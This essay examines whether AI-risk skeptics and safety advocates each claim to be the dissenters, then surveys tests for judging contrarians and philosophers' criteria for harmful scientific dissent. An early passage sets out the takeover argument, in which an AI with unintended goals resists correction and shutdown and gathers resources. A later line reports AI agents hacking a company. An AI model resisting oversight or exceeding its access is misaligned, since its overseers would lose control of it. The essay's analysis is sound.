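# AI risk skeptics as self-described dissenters, and whether each side judges dissent by the same rules

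## AI risk skeptics and the claim to be the dissenters

In late 2026 the science writer Philip Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect, that the AI industry had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and that it was time to challenge that story. In his account, skeptics are the dissenters because the people who warn of extinction have the industry's support.

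Ball's target is AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI risk skeptic thinks this risk is unfounded, greatly overstated or a distraction, whatever they think of AI's other harms. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, charities, company teams and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Many skeptics now describe that field as a rich, well-connected establishment and themselves as outsiders. Safety advocates used to say the same thing with the roles reversed, and some still do. This leaves open who is dissenting, from what, and whether either side judges dissent by rules it would accept from its opponents.

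### The argument and the people who doubt it

The case for worry begins with AI companies' attempt to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including designing AI. If the companies succeed, each generation of systems can help build the next. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, pictures a computer that builds a slightly smarter computer, which builds a smarter one still, until no human can understand or control the process. Engineers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their goals line by line, and they have no method that guarantees a system will end up with the goals they intended. A system with other goals would have reason to resist correction and gather resources, because a shutdown or a shortage of computing power gets in the way of almost any goal. If it were also far more capable than people, they might be unable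 to stop it. Proponents of this argument think the chance is high enough, and the loss large enough, to justify a lot of precaution even without certainty.

Skeptics reject this argument at different points, and some barely engage with it.

AI ethics critics hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploited labor. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich. This is mainly a claim about attention and who gains from it, so the risk could be real even if the claim is entirely right.

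Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that fear of AI is the main obstacle. In 2026 their most powerful ally is the US president. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and that his administration argues the safety worldview would put America behind China. Losing the lead to China would be a serious drawback of caution, but it doesn't affect whether the danger exists.

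Scaling skeptics hold that enlarging current AI systems will not produce human-level general intelligence. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network methods behind today's AI. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported LeCun's remarks in Seoul that October. Outside mathematics and software, he said, present systems replay knowledge people have already accumulated, and they do not understand the physical world well enough to threaten anyone's control of it. He thinks progress to human-level intelligence requires a new kind of system that can predict what will happen next in its surroundings. His own company is trying to build one, so if he is right about current methods, that would only postpone the worry and move it to a different design. Whatever the method, he expects progress to be gradual across many fields, so that no superhuman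 system could appear suddenly and take over.

Others, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accept that AI will have very large effects but expect them to come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organizations change how they work than on how fast the technology improves. Their position fits poorly into a division between two opposing camps, though even a newspaper-style guide such as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) allows for "a cautious middle".

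Any such sorting is rough. In 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided the field into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and bad. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that this got the people and their beliefs wrong, and proposed at least nine groups. One is made up of technical skeptics who enjoy finding out what AI systems cannot do. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) agreed that this described him, in a post with the same title as Riley's. Someone can belong to that group without having an opinion about extinction, so counting every critic of AI as an AI risk skeptic would overstate how many there are.

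### How the roles became contested

In the 2000s, only a small circle worried about AI risk, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and few AI researchers paid attention. Many of the people who later took up the concern came through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and whose donors fund much of the AI safety field. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) traces the movement's origins in charity to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how wealthy technology donors later spent a decade funding efforts to make elite institutions take AI risk seriously, which created a pipeline of people into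 AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Even with this influence, people in the movement can still think of themselves as a small group that was ignored.

An early quarrel over motives came in February 2019, when OpenAI released only a reduced version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. New Scientist replied the next day that the fears were exaggerated. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, retold the episode in support of LeCun and added a later test in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of ten and a smaller one 6.72. These scores are weak evidence against OpenAI's decision in February, because the smaller version tested was the one it released in August.

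In 2023 concern about AI risk became respectable. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of the leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign it.

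Those signatures helped each side make its case. Critics could no longer dismiss safety advocates as knowing nothing about AI, but they could now point out that the people issuing the warning were also selling the product. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the AI chief executives with those of the tobacco industry, but says it is more likely that they noticed the existential-risk story worked and kept promoting it than that they made a secret agreement.

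Attention then faded. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. The argument about who was the establishment continued. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025).

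The dispute over AI risk reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Dozens of members of Congress called for action. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how quickly others responded with accusations of their own. The researcher Parker Thayer saw the start of a "well-funded PR operation" for regulation, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spoke of a "psy op". Within a week the Pentagon had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

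### Four ways to be a dissenter

By this point both sides could truthfully say that powerful people were against them. "Dissenter" covers at least four conditions, and they come apart.

A person can dissent in *opinion*, by holding a view that most of some relevant group rejects. They can also have less *money* than their opponents, lack *power*, meaning that officials and executives do not act on their view, or suffer *punishment* for it, such as losing a job, a grant or a platform.

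LeCun is an outsider in opinion within one small, eminent group, but an insider by most other measures. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that he is the only one of the three Turing laureates who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported in June that he was raising $1 billion for his new venture. His views also have some support in government. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", and the US Treasury Secretary also put the blame on management. Nor does he appear to have been punished for his opinions, which he spent 2026 giving to audiences and reporters in Paris, New York and Seoul.

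A claim to be in the minority is not very informative unless the speaker names the group. A poll that Nolan and Forlini cite found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, which would make LeCun a dissenter among the public too. The academic literature looks less settled. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarizes a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers. They concluded that the plausibility of AI escaping human control remains "highly contested".

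Safety advocates' status as outsiders is just as mixed. Amodei runs one of the richest AI companies in the world and has testified before the Senate, but the current administration treats the movement around him as an enemy. Coxon gave up a job, though he resigned and was not dismissed for his views. Poverty does not distinguish the two sides either. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) warned that Anthropic's stock-market listing would send billions of dollars to effective altruism, and also asked for 97 more paid subscribers to cover the year's bills. Torres is plainly the outsider in that quarrel when it comes to money, but this does not show whether Torres is right about effective altruism.

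### Judging both sides by one rule

One shortcut in judging outsiders is crank-detection, which means dismissing a claim because its proponents show outward signs such as missing credentials, grandiosity or isolation, without examining the argument. LeCun came close to this when he told Forlini that effective altruists in AI companies suffer from "paranoia", and called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". Josh Marshall's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, in Talking Points Memo, is harder to classify. Marshall distrusted a report on AI risk by the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US government, because its footnotes led mostly to people he calls "top-line weirdos", including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But he also says he has seen enough of their reasoning to find it sloppy, which is a judgment on substance. He doesn't conclude that the risk is imaginary, only that he doesn't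 know whom to believe, which seems to be true of most non-experts.

Galileo-style reasoning, by contrast, treats rejection or ridicule by authorities as a reason to take a view more seriously. The Inquisition condemned Galileo, who turned out to be right, but authorities also reject many people who turn out to be wrong. LeCun borrows the imagery when he accuses Amodei of a new medieval obscurantism. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he also likened US limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models to a ban on the printing press. But he never argues that opposition makes him more likely to be right. Bregman, on the safety side, comes near that argument with a story about reasonable people laughing at "crazy people", but he rests his case on their record of predictions, which an outsider can check.

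Neither shortcut is always foolish. The suspicious thing is to use crank-detection on opponents and save Galileo for friends. Symmetric use means applying one rule to both sides with the same threshold, and a simple swap test can show whether someone is doing it:

1. State the rule behind the judgment in general words, without naming a side.
2. Replace one side's name with the other's, and put in the corresponding facts.
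3. Ask whether the speaker would still accept the conclusion.

According to Ough, Thayer noticed that accounts warning of AI doom had amplified Coxon's posts within minutes, that the people behind them shared funders with the AI companies, and that the timing suited a new bill. The rule behind this charge might be that when people with overlapping funders push a message together at a politically useful moment, it should be treated as a campaign and given little weight as evidence. That rule would also discount much of the backlash against safety advocates. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and found that attacks on safety advocates spiked right after Coxon's resignation. He traced much of the posting to people with links to the Trump administration or to AI companies, and to advocacy groups, some of which get money from the venture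 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The test also applies to Johnston, as he accepts when he writes that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. But he searched for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so he was bound to find some. A fair comparison would need the same search of safety advocates' posts. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and his rule gives no reason to discount them.

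Swapping the sides can test a defense as well as an accusation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge of corporate motives partly by pointing out that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is a good reason to think they are sincere, though it doesn't show that they are correct. The same reasoning applies equally to LeCun, who was dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded his present company.

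A speaker can rig the test by writing a rule so narrow that it fits only one side, such as "distrust anyone who has attended an effective altruism conference". The remedy is to ask why that feature should make a person unreliable, and then apply the swap to that reason. A speaker can also pass the test honestly with a bad rule, since someone who ignores everybody with a funder is consistent but will learn very little.

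Applying the same rule to both sides can also produce different verdicts. Suppose the rule is to discount speakers who get more than half their income from people who profit when the speakers are believed. If one speaker gets 80% of their income that way and another gets 10%, a reader who applies the rule to both will discount only the first. The same is true of judging people by their track records. Bregman trusts Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who warns of catastrophe, over Ed Zitron, a writer who calls AI a bubble, because Kokotajlo's predictions came true and Zitron's did not. Reaching different verdicts is fine, but the way Bregman counts predictions is harder to defend. He cites a review of 26 predictions for Zitron but picks out two successes from Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

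## Rules of thumb for judging a contrarian

A contrarian is someone who holds a view that most experts reject. Most people lack the time or training to check a contrarian's arguments, so they look for clues in how the person behaves and talks about critics. Writers have been collecting such clues since the 1950s, mostly with astrology, quack medicine and strange physics in mind. Some of these clues are informative, but others sound persuasive without helping an outsider judge the view, the best known being the comparison with Galileo.

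### They laughed at Galileo too

The Galileo gambit, the boldest form of Galileo-style reasoning, is the argument that authorities reject me as they rejected Galileo, so I will turn out to be right. Logicians call it an association fallacy because it assumes that two people who share one trait must share another. It has the same form as arguing that since one con artist has black hair, the next black-haired man is a con artist. In *The Galileo Gambit*, Richard (2026) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's reply that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Richard's main example is the dispute over Didier Raoult, who promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine during the COVID-19 pandemic. Raoult was among France's most cited infectious-disease researchers, so the gambit is not limited to people on the fringe.

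The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro (2015), in *The Argument Form “Appeal to Galileo”*, builds on Marianne Doury's study of about thirty French television debates on astrology, homeopathy and similar subjects. Doury found that speakers compared their whole situation to Galileo's trial and concluded either that their claim was true or, more moderately, that critics should suspend judgment for now. Finocchiaro thinks it is usually a mistake to dismiss this argument as a fallacy, because hardly anyone offers unpopularity as their only reason. He would rather ask how good the comparison is. Galileo had worked out an alternative to the view he rejected, which a person who merely denies the consensus has not done. Galileo also faced both Church officials who knew little astronomy and scholars who disagreed with him on the merits. A contrarian whose critics are mostly scholars is in an ordinary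 scientific dispute, even if it feels like persecution.

Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, did badly by this standard in a 2011 debate. Asked about climate change, he said that "Galileo got outvoted for a spell" but gave no rival account of the climate.

The moderate conclusion is easier to defend, and a case from 1988 shows its limits. The French immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported that a solution of antibodies still affected blood cells after his team had diluted it tenfold sixty times or more, long past the point where any antibody should have been left. One of his defenders urged critics to examine the test tubes rather than behave like the men who refused to look through Galileo's telescope. The journal Nature, which had published the results, sent a team to investigate. The effect disappeared once the investigators hid from the researchers which tubes held which dilution. Asking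 for a test was reasonable, but the comparison with Galileo was much weaker after the test. Benveniste never accepted defeat, and Finocchiaro writes that he increasingly saw himself as a new Galileo.

### Signs of a crank

Martin Gardner took the critics' side in his 1952 book about pseudoscience, *In the Name of Science*. Michael Shermer summarized its advice in Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002). Gardner considered isolation the most important sign of a crank. Cranks do not try their ideas out on colleagues or send them to journals, or they do and the journals reject them. He also saw a tendency toward paranoia, with five symptoms: the crank thinks himself a genius, regards his colleagues as blockheads, believes they persecute him, attacks the greatest scientists and best-established theories, and writes in jargon he invented.

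Other people turned the signs into scores. *A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1962), written for RAND, contains a checklist of thirteen items. Some concern the work, such as whether other people can verify it and whether it makes predictions. Others concern its author, including humility, paranoia and the "Fulton non sequitur", which is the Galileo gambit with the steamboat builder Robert Fulton in Galileo's place. *The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematician John Baez, is a more lighthearted version for physics. It gives 20 points for bringing up past ridicule of one's theories, 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo, and 50, the heaviest penalty, for claiming a revolutionary theory that makes no testable predictions. That order seems right because a theory without predictions can't be checked, whereas a vain person may still be right about physics.

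People compiled most of these signs by looking at cranks, but judging a sign's worth also requires knowing how often it appears among contrarians who were right. *Martin Gardner's Signs of a Crank* (2010), a post on Skepticblog, comes close to this problem when it discusses jargon. It concedes that all new sciences need new names, but says that far more crank theories than real ones have made-up names. That may be true only because there are far more crank theories. If cranks and pioneers coin words at the same rate, jargon doesn't help tell them apart.

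The post also tells readers to watch for the signs in themselves, which is good advice but hard to follow. Gardner wrote in a later preface that his first edition had brought many angry letters, mostly from readers who objected to only one chapter and thought the others excellent. These readers accepted his way of identifying cranks when he applied it to other people. Homeopaths, for example, were insulted to appear in the same book as osteopaths.

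His own judgment was uneven too. He predicted that public interest in Immanuel Velikovsky, who explained ancient myths by cosmic catastrophes, and in L. Ron Hubbard would soon fade. He was right about Velikovsky but wrong about Hubbard, who founded Scientology. Still, that error was about how popular Hubbard's ideas would be, and has no bearing on whether they were true.

### Hanson's four excuses

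The economist Robin Hanson calls himself a contrarian in many ways in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), but his earlier *Contrarian Excuses* (2009) starts from the premise that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones. An honest contrarian should therefore accept that neutral outsiders will give most contrarian views a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. Anyone who wants more credence than that has to point to a strong outside indicator, a sign of reliability that a non-expert can check without judging the argument itself, such as a record of correct predictions.

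Hanson thinks most contrarians prefer one of four excuses. One is that people laughed at Galileo too. This shows only that contrarians are sometimes right, and Hanson asks whether they aspire to anything more.

Hanson agrees with those who say the standard experts are biased, but says one can find at least as many biases that plausibly afflict contrarians. A person who has staked their reputation on being the only one to see the truth has a reason to keep believing they are right. Feeling unbiased doesn't show that a person is unbiased, because biased people feel that way too.

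Others point out that they have written far more than their critics. Advocates of a theory nearly always write more about it, since they care about it and most critics have other work, so volume doesn't settle who is right. Astrologers, for example, have written more about astrology than astronomers have.

The last excuse is that few people who have studied the theory closely disagree with it. But the people willing to study it at length are mostly those who already found it attractive. If a critic does read everything, the advocates can write more and complain that the critic hasn't read that, or object that the critic knows too little mathematics or sociology. Hanson says there is usually some definition of a valid critic that leaves the advocates in the majority.

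These last two rules are hard on anyone whose theory really is difficult. Sometimes a contrarian is right because of the details, and a critic who hasn't read them isn't much use. Hanson answers that he is talking about what outsiders should believe given limited attention, and that a contrarian who wants to convince them doesn't "get to choose their rationality standard". Someone who has read and understood the whole argument may reasonably believe something else, but can't expect strangers to take their word for it.

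Hanson gives no figures for how often contrarians are wrong. The blog post *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* offers one reader's experience in support. The blogger used to take popular contrarian claims seriously, but found them poorly supported whenever he looked into the full debate. His examples include Bryan Caplan's claim that education is useless, Alexey Guzey's that sleep is overrated, and Hanson's own that medicine does little for health, which the blogger would bet against at nine to one. He thinks such views spread because they are fun to read, while few people read the dull literature reviews that support the consensus.

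This is one person's tally of blogs he happened to follow, and some commenters said he had misunderstood Hanson's claim about medicine. Another commenter noticed a selection effect. Contrarians who are right and write well tend to win people over and stop being called contrarians, so those still called contrarians at any moment will look worse than contrarians in general.

### What a sign is worth

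An invented example shows why Hanson dismisses the complaint about ridicule but would listen to an outside indicator. Suppose that out of 1,000 contrarian claims, 20 are right and 980 are wrong.

Now suppose that nine out of ten contrarians complain of ridicule, whether they are right or wrong. Then 18 of the people complaining are right and 882 are wrong. An outsider who hears the complaint knows only that the speaker is one of these 900, so the chance that the speaker is right is still 2%.

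An indicator found in 60% of right contrarians and 10% of wrong ones does much better. It would be present in 12 of the 20 who are right and 98 of the 980 who are wrong, so a contrarian with it has about an 11% chance of being right (12 of 110). If a second indicator is just as good and independent of the first, the chance for someone with both rises to about 42%.

| What the outsider knows | Right claims | Wrong claims | Chance of being right |
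|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim is contrarian | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| The speaker complains of ridicule | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| The speaker has one indicator | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| The speaker has two independent indicators | 7.2 | 9.8 | 42% |

The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two frequencies. Here the odds start at 1 to 49. Each indicator multiplies them by six, because 60% is six times 10%. The first raises them to 6 to 49 and the second to 36 to 49. The complaint about ridicule leaves the odds unchanged, because its ratio is one.

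The indicators must be independent, meaning that among contrarians who are right, having one doesn't make the other more likely, and the same holds among those who are wrong. If a contrarian cites a famous professor's praise and then an invitation to speak at that professor's conference, the invitation adds almost nothing, and the chance that the contrarian is right stays near 11%. The starting figure matters as much as independence, and nobody knows what it is. If 10% of contrarian claims were right, one indicator would raise the chance to 40% and two independent ones to 80%.

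A sign of a crank works the same way in reverse. If 90% of wrong contrarians and 45% of right ones invented their own jargon, hearing the jargon would halve the odds that a contrarian is right, leaving a chance of about 1%. Long-lasting ridicule might be another such sign. Finocchiaro cites a French critic, Norbert Bensaïd, who argued that hardly any scientific truth since Galileo has stayed rejected for long, and that neither Pasteur nor Einstein died scorned by everyone. If that is right, a contrarian who boasts of thirty years of rejection gives outsiders a reason to believe them less.

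### The case for trusting some contrarians

With these numbers, someone who always sides with the experts would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 20 correct contrarians. In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Scott Alexander's story about a security guard who concludes that every noise at night is the wind. A guard who stops checking for that reason is almost always right but no longer useful. Knowing which contrarians to check would therefore be very valuable.

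In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky proposed a way to find contrarians who think carefully. He suggested that some people are contrarian by temperament, so a person who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. Others reach an unpopular view through careful thought, which should also help them on other questions. To find this second group, he would see who is right on disputed questions whose answers are certain, then look at what else those people believe. He imagined polling ten thousand educated people. If the ones with the right answers were unusually confident in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion again.

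The results depend on the opening questions. Yudkowsky considered three answers beyond doubt: there is no God, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is true (every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality), and "zombies" physically identical to humans but without consciousness could not exist. Philosophers and physicists still argue about these. A commenter asked how someone who can't follow the mathematics could be certain of many-worlds, and Yudkowsky replied that the answers only had to be true, not easy. That is correct, but the poll's designer has to know that they are true, because a mistaken designer will select people who share the mistake.

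Yudkowsky himself warned that a longer list of questions would be more likely to contain a wrong answer, and one of his own examples illustrates the risk. He named diet as a subject on which the majority was disastrously wrong, and cited the journalist Gary Taubes as a critic who had caught nutrition scientists ignoring their own experiments. By 2017 he listed Taubes's theory of obesity, which he had supported, among the contrarian claims on which he had been badly wrong.

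Alexander later asked more broadly whether there is a "general factor of correctness", meaning that people who are right about one controversy tend to be right about unrelated ones. He noted that a test would have to count only departures from expert opinion. Otherwise, people who always agree with the experts would score highest, and nobody would learn anything from them. An economist who accepted an early date for the settlement of the Americas before archaeologists did would score a point, and might then deserve a little more trust on economics.

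The evidence for such a factor is weak. In a survey of readers of the website LessWrong, Alexander found that people whose confidence matched how often they were right were slightly more likely to believe in global warming. The correlation was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. Global warming is also the consensus view, so we can learn little about contrarians from this result. He was more impressed by forecasting tournaments, where the same small group kept beating everyone else, though only on questions about international affairs.

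Luck also affects who turns out to be right. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that Aristotle believed in a southern continent for poor reasons, while the navigator Matthew Flinders gave it "no probability" in 1814, after decades of voyages had failed to find one. Flinders was wrong even though he had better evidence. A test of correctness would need many questions to distinguish good judgment from lucky guesses.

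### Where experts fail

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky looked at the experts' situation instead of the contrarian's character. He starts with the stock market, where anyone who notices that a big company's shares are too cheap can make money by buying them, and the buying corrects the price. An amateur who thinks they have found such a bargain should therefore doubt themselves. Similarly, a $20 bill that seems to have lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake, because otherwise someone would have picked it up.

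Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. Nobody could make money by correcting it. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy did better, and outsiders could not change its policy, so an error could last for years even if many economists saw it. In 2013 a new governor began to create far more money, and the economy soon grew by 2.3% after a period of decline.

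This is a single case over a short period, so it doesn't prove much about the policy or about Yudkowsky. Nobel laureates had also criticized the bank, so he was choosing between experts rather than overruling all of them. He considers choosing between experts much easier than making an original contribution to a field, and one reader took it to be the core of the book. Bad incentives also show only where an error could survive, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that it would not have been surprising if the bank had been competent. In the fourth chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that working out which institutions fail is perilous.

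In his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "a little gem of a book" and accepted its main distinction. He most admired a long dialogue in which two humans try to explain to an alien why American hospitals lack an intravenous baby food with the right fats, although babies die or suffer brain damage without it. Their explanation involves regulators, politicians, voters and journalists, none of whom can fix the problem alone.

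But Aaronson doubted that such traps explain most failures. In about two thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he said, he ended up facing one person who could have solved the problem without giving anything up and chose not to. If his experience is typical, a contrarian who studies only incentives will miss many institutional failures. He also thought the last third of the book was weaker, because Yudkowsky describes advice he gave people but leaves out the details, so readers can't tell whether the advice was good.

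Aaronson's remarks on his own field, theoretical computer science, suggest that outsiders have the least excuse for going unrecognized in fields like it. It is full of well-defined problems, the work needs no expensive equipment, and anyone who solves a problem gets credit. A neglected genius can publish a proof. Even so, Aaronson wondered why it took outsiders to invent Bitcoin and quantum computing.

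### Contrarians who certify themselves

These ideas are easy to misuse. A person could decide that the experts in some field have bad incentives, choose a few of their own beliefs as the test of good judgment, and conclude that they are one of the correct contrarians. Alexander, who liked the book, described it in his *Book Review* (2017) as partly "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". One of Aaronson's readers complained more harshly that Yudkowsky suspects everybody's incentives except his own.

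Aaronson replied that plenty of people think they are unbiased and everyone else is irrational, and that the interesting ones are right about this at least a few times. He finds that enough reason to listen to them, but not to agree with them. This is a good reason to read contrarians, but it helps less with deciding whom to believe, since most readers can't check the arguments as well as Aaronson can. The Bayesian Investor blog's review of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) sets a stricter test. It argues that people who claim to see how to fix the failures the book describes should have decent evidence that they are above average, because if the average voter could see how, somebody would probably have fixed them already. This is close to Hanson's demand for outside indicators, which one of his readers had already used against warnings about AI.

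*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) answers such demands with an imaginary conversation set in 2010. A character, Pat Modesto, doubts that Yudkowsky's plan to write Harry Potter fan fiction will achieve much, and reminds him that being wrong feels just like being right. Yudkowsky's character answers that people can say this to someone who is right as easily as to someone who is wrong, so it doesn't help tell the two apart. He is correct, and the same reasoning rebuts the complaint about ridicule. He also accuses skeptics of picking whatever comparison group predicts failure. But a contrarian can just as easily claim that no comparison group applies to them, and Yudkowsky's character does roughly that.

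In the same conversation, Yudkowsky's character gives the story a 10% chance of becoming as popular as it later did, and Pat says 0.1% would be generous. Yudkowsky wrote both characters' lines, and he wrote most of this in 2014, when he already knew the story had succeeded. If he had published the 10% forecast in 2010, it would count as a small outside indicator in his favor. Letting his critics choose the questions before anyone knew the answers could similarly make his proposed poll more convincing.

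## Philosophical criteria for harmful dissent, applied to both sides

Hanson's rules are for an outsider deciding how much to believe a contrarian. Philosophers of science have worked on the related problem of how to recognize dissent that damages research and public decisions. They don't want to discourage dissent in general. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were in the minority when they argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and they were right. Even a mistaken critic can find a weak point in an accepted theory and prompt its defenders to repair it.

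Tobacco is the standard case of harmful dissent. From the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that denied the link between smoking and lung cancer. Governments were slower to regulate cigarettes while the science looked unsettled, so the companies didn't have to win the argument. The industry wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product", as Elliott notes in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*.

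### What makes dissent harmful

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, tried to work out what is wrong with such campaigns. They began with the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the fourth report of the UN's climate panel. Wanting a particular answer is not enough to make the institute's campaign objectionable, because scientists usually expect a particular answer and tend to doubt their own work first when they don't get it. Political and economic motives are not enough either, since people who want money or fame can still do good science, and competition for credit can spread researchers across more lines of work. Research by people who cared nothing for the truth would be worse, but it is hard to prove that anyone is like that, and some climate skeptics may be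 sincere. The same difficulty affects the AI dispute, where each side spends a lot of effort on the other's motives.

Biddle and Leuschner looked instead at what the dissent did to climate science. In 1998 Michael Mann and two colleagues published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, argued that the shape came from a statistical choice. Climate scientists soon pointed out that McIntyre and McKitrick's own analysis had discarded a real pattern in the data as noise. A Wall Street Journal article nevertheless treated McIntyre as a modern Galileo, and a congressman then cited it in a letter demanding Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to get legal advice and spend time on objections that scientists had already answered.

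Attacks like this can also frighten other researchers. Two historians heard from a colleague that some scientists on the UN climate panel avoided strong claims in case skeptics attacked them. Biddle and Leuschner accept that more research is needed to show how far this has changed the field's conclusions.

### Four conditions

Their account relies on inductive risk, the harm that follows from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that people should want much stronger evidence for the safety of a drug than for the absence of defects in a batch of belt buckles.

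People can also use this reasoning to excuse bias. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, found a link with harm to health, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. That made a false alarm less likely but a real danger much easier to miss. A company could defend this as a legitimate choice about which error to avoid. Following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, Biddle and Leuschner answer that the researchers broke an established convention of toxicology by not choosing animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

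They conclude that dissent from a claim holds back knowledge when all four of these conditions are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. The research protects producers from the cost of a false alarm, at the price of exposing the public to a danger that researchers might miss.
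4. Those two risks fall mostly on different people.

The tobacco companies' denial that smoking is dangerous meets all four criteria. A false alarm would have reduced their sales, but denying a real danger led to the deaths of smokers and people around them. By contrast, someone who rejects Einstein's theory that simultaneity is relative may violate every standard in physics without slowing the field's progress. No powerful group stands to gain from the objection, so Congress doesn't make physicists testify in response.

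Dissent that meets all of the conditions is harmful, but dissent that fails one may be harmful too. The conditions also depend on how society currently works. Bad research might do little damage if politicians and think tanks stopped spreading it.

### Counterexamples and repairs

De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018), in *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that the usual criteria for bad dissent are flawed. Boaz Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, reports two of their counterexamples. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS and people who spread fears about childhood vaccines are clear cases of harmful dissent, but neither group protects producers. If anything, they cost drug companies money. Even climate denial is a mixed case, because both oil companies and alternative energy companies have a stake in the argument. These cases don't refute an account that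 gives only sufficient conditions, but such an account is much less useful if it misses HIV denial.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also point out that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, since one group sees a signal where the other sees noise. They had argued in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) that targeting dissent is misguided and dangerous. They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy, so that bad dissent finds a smaller audience. That would help, but Elliott objects that trust takes a long time to build, while journalists and officials have to decide now whom to listen to.

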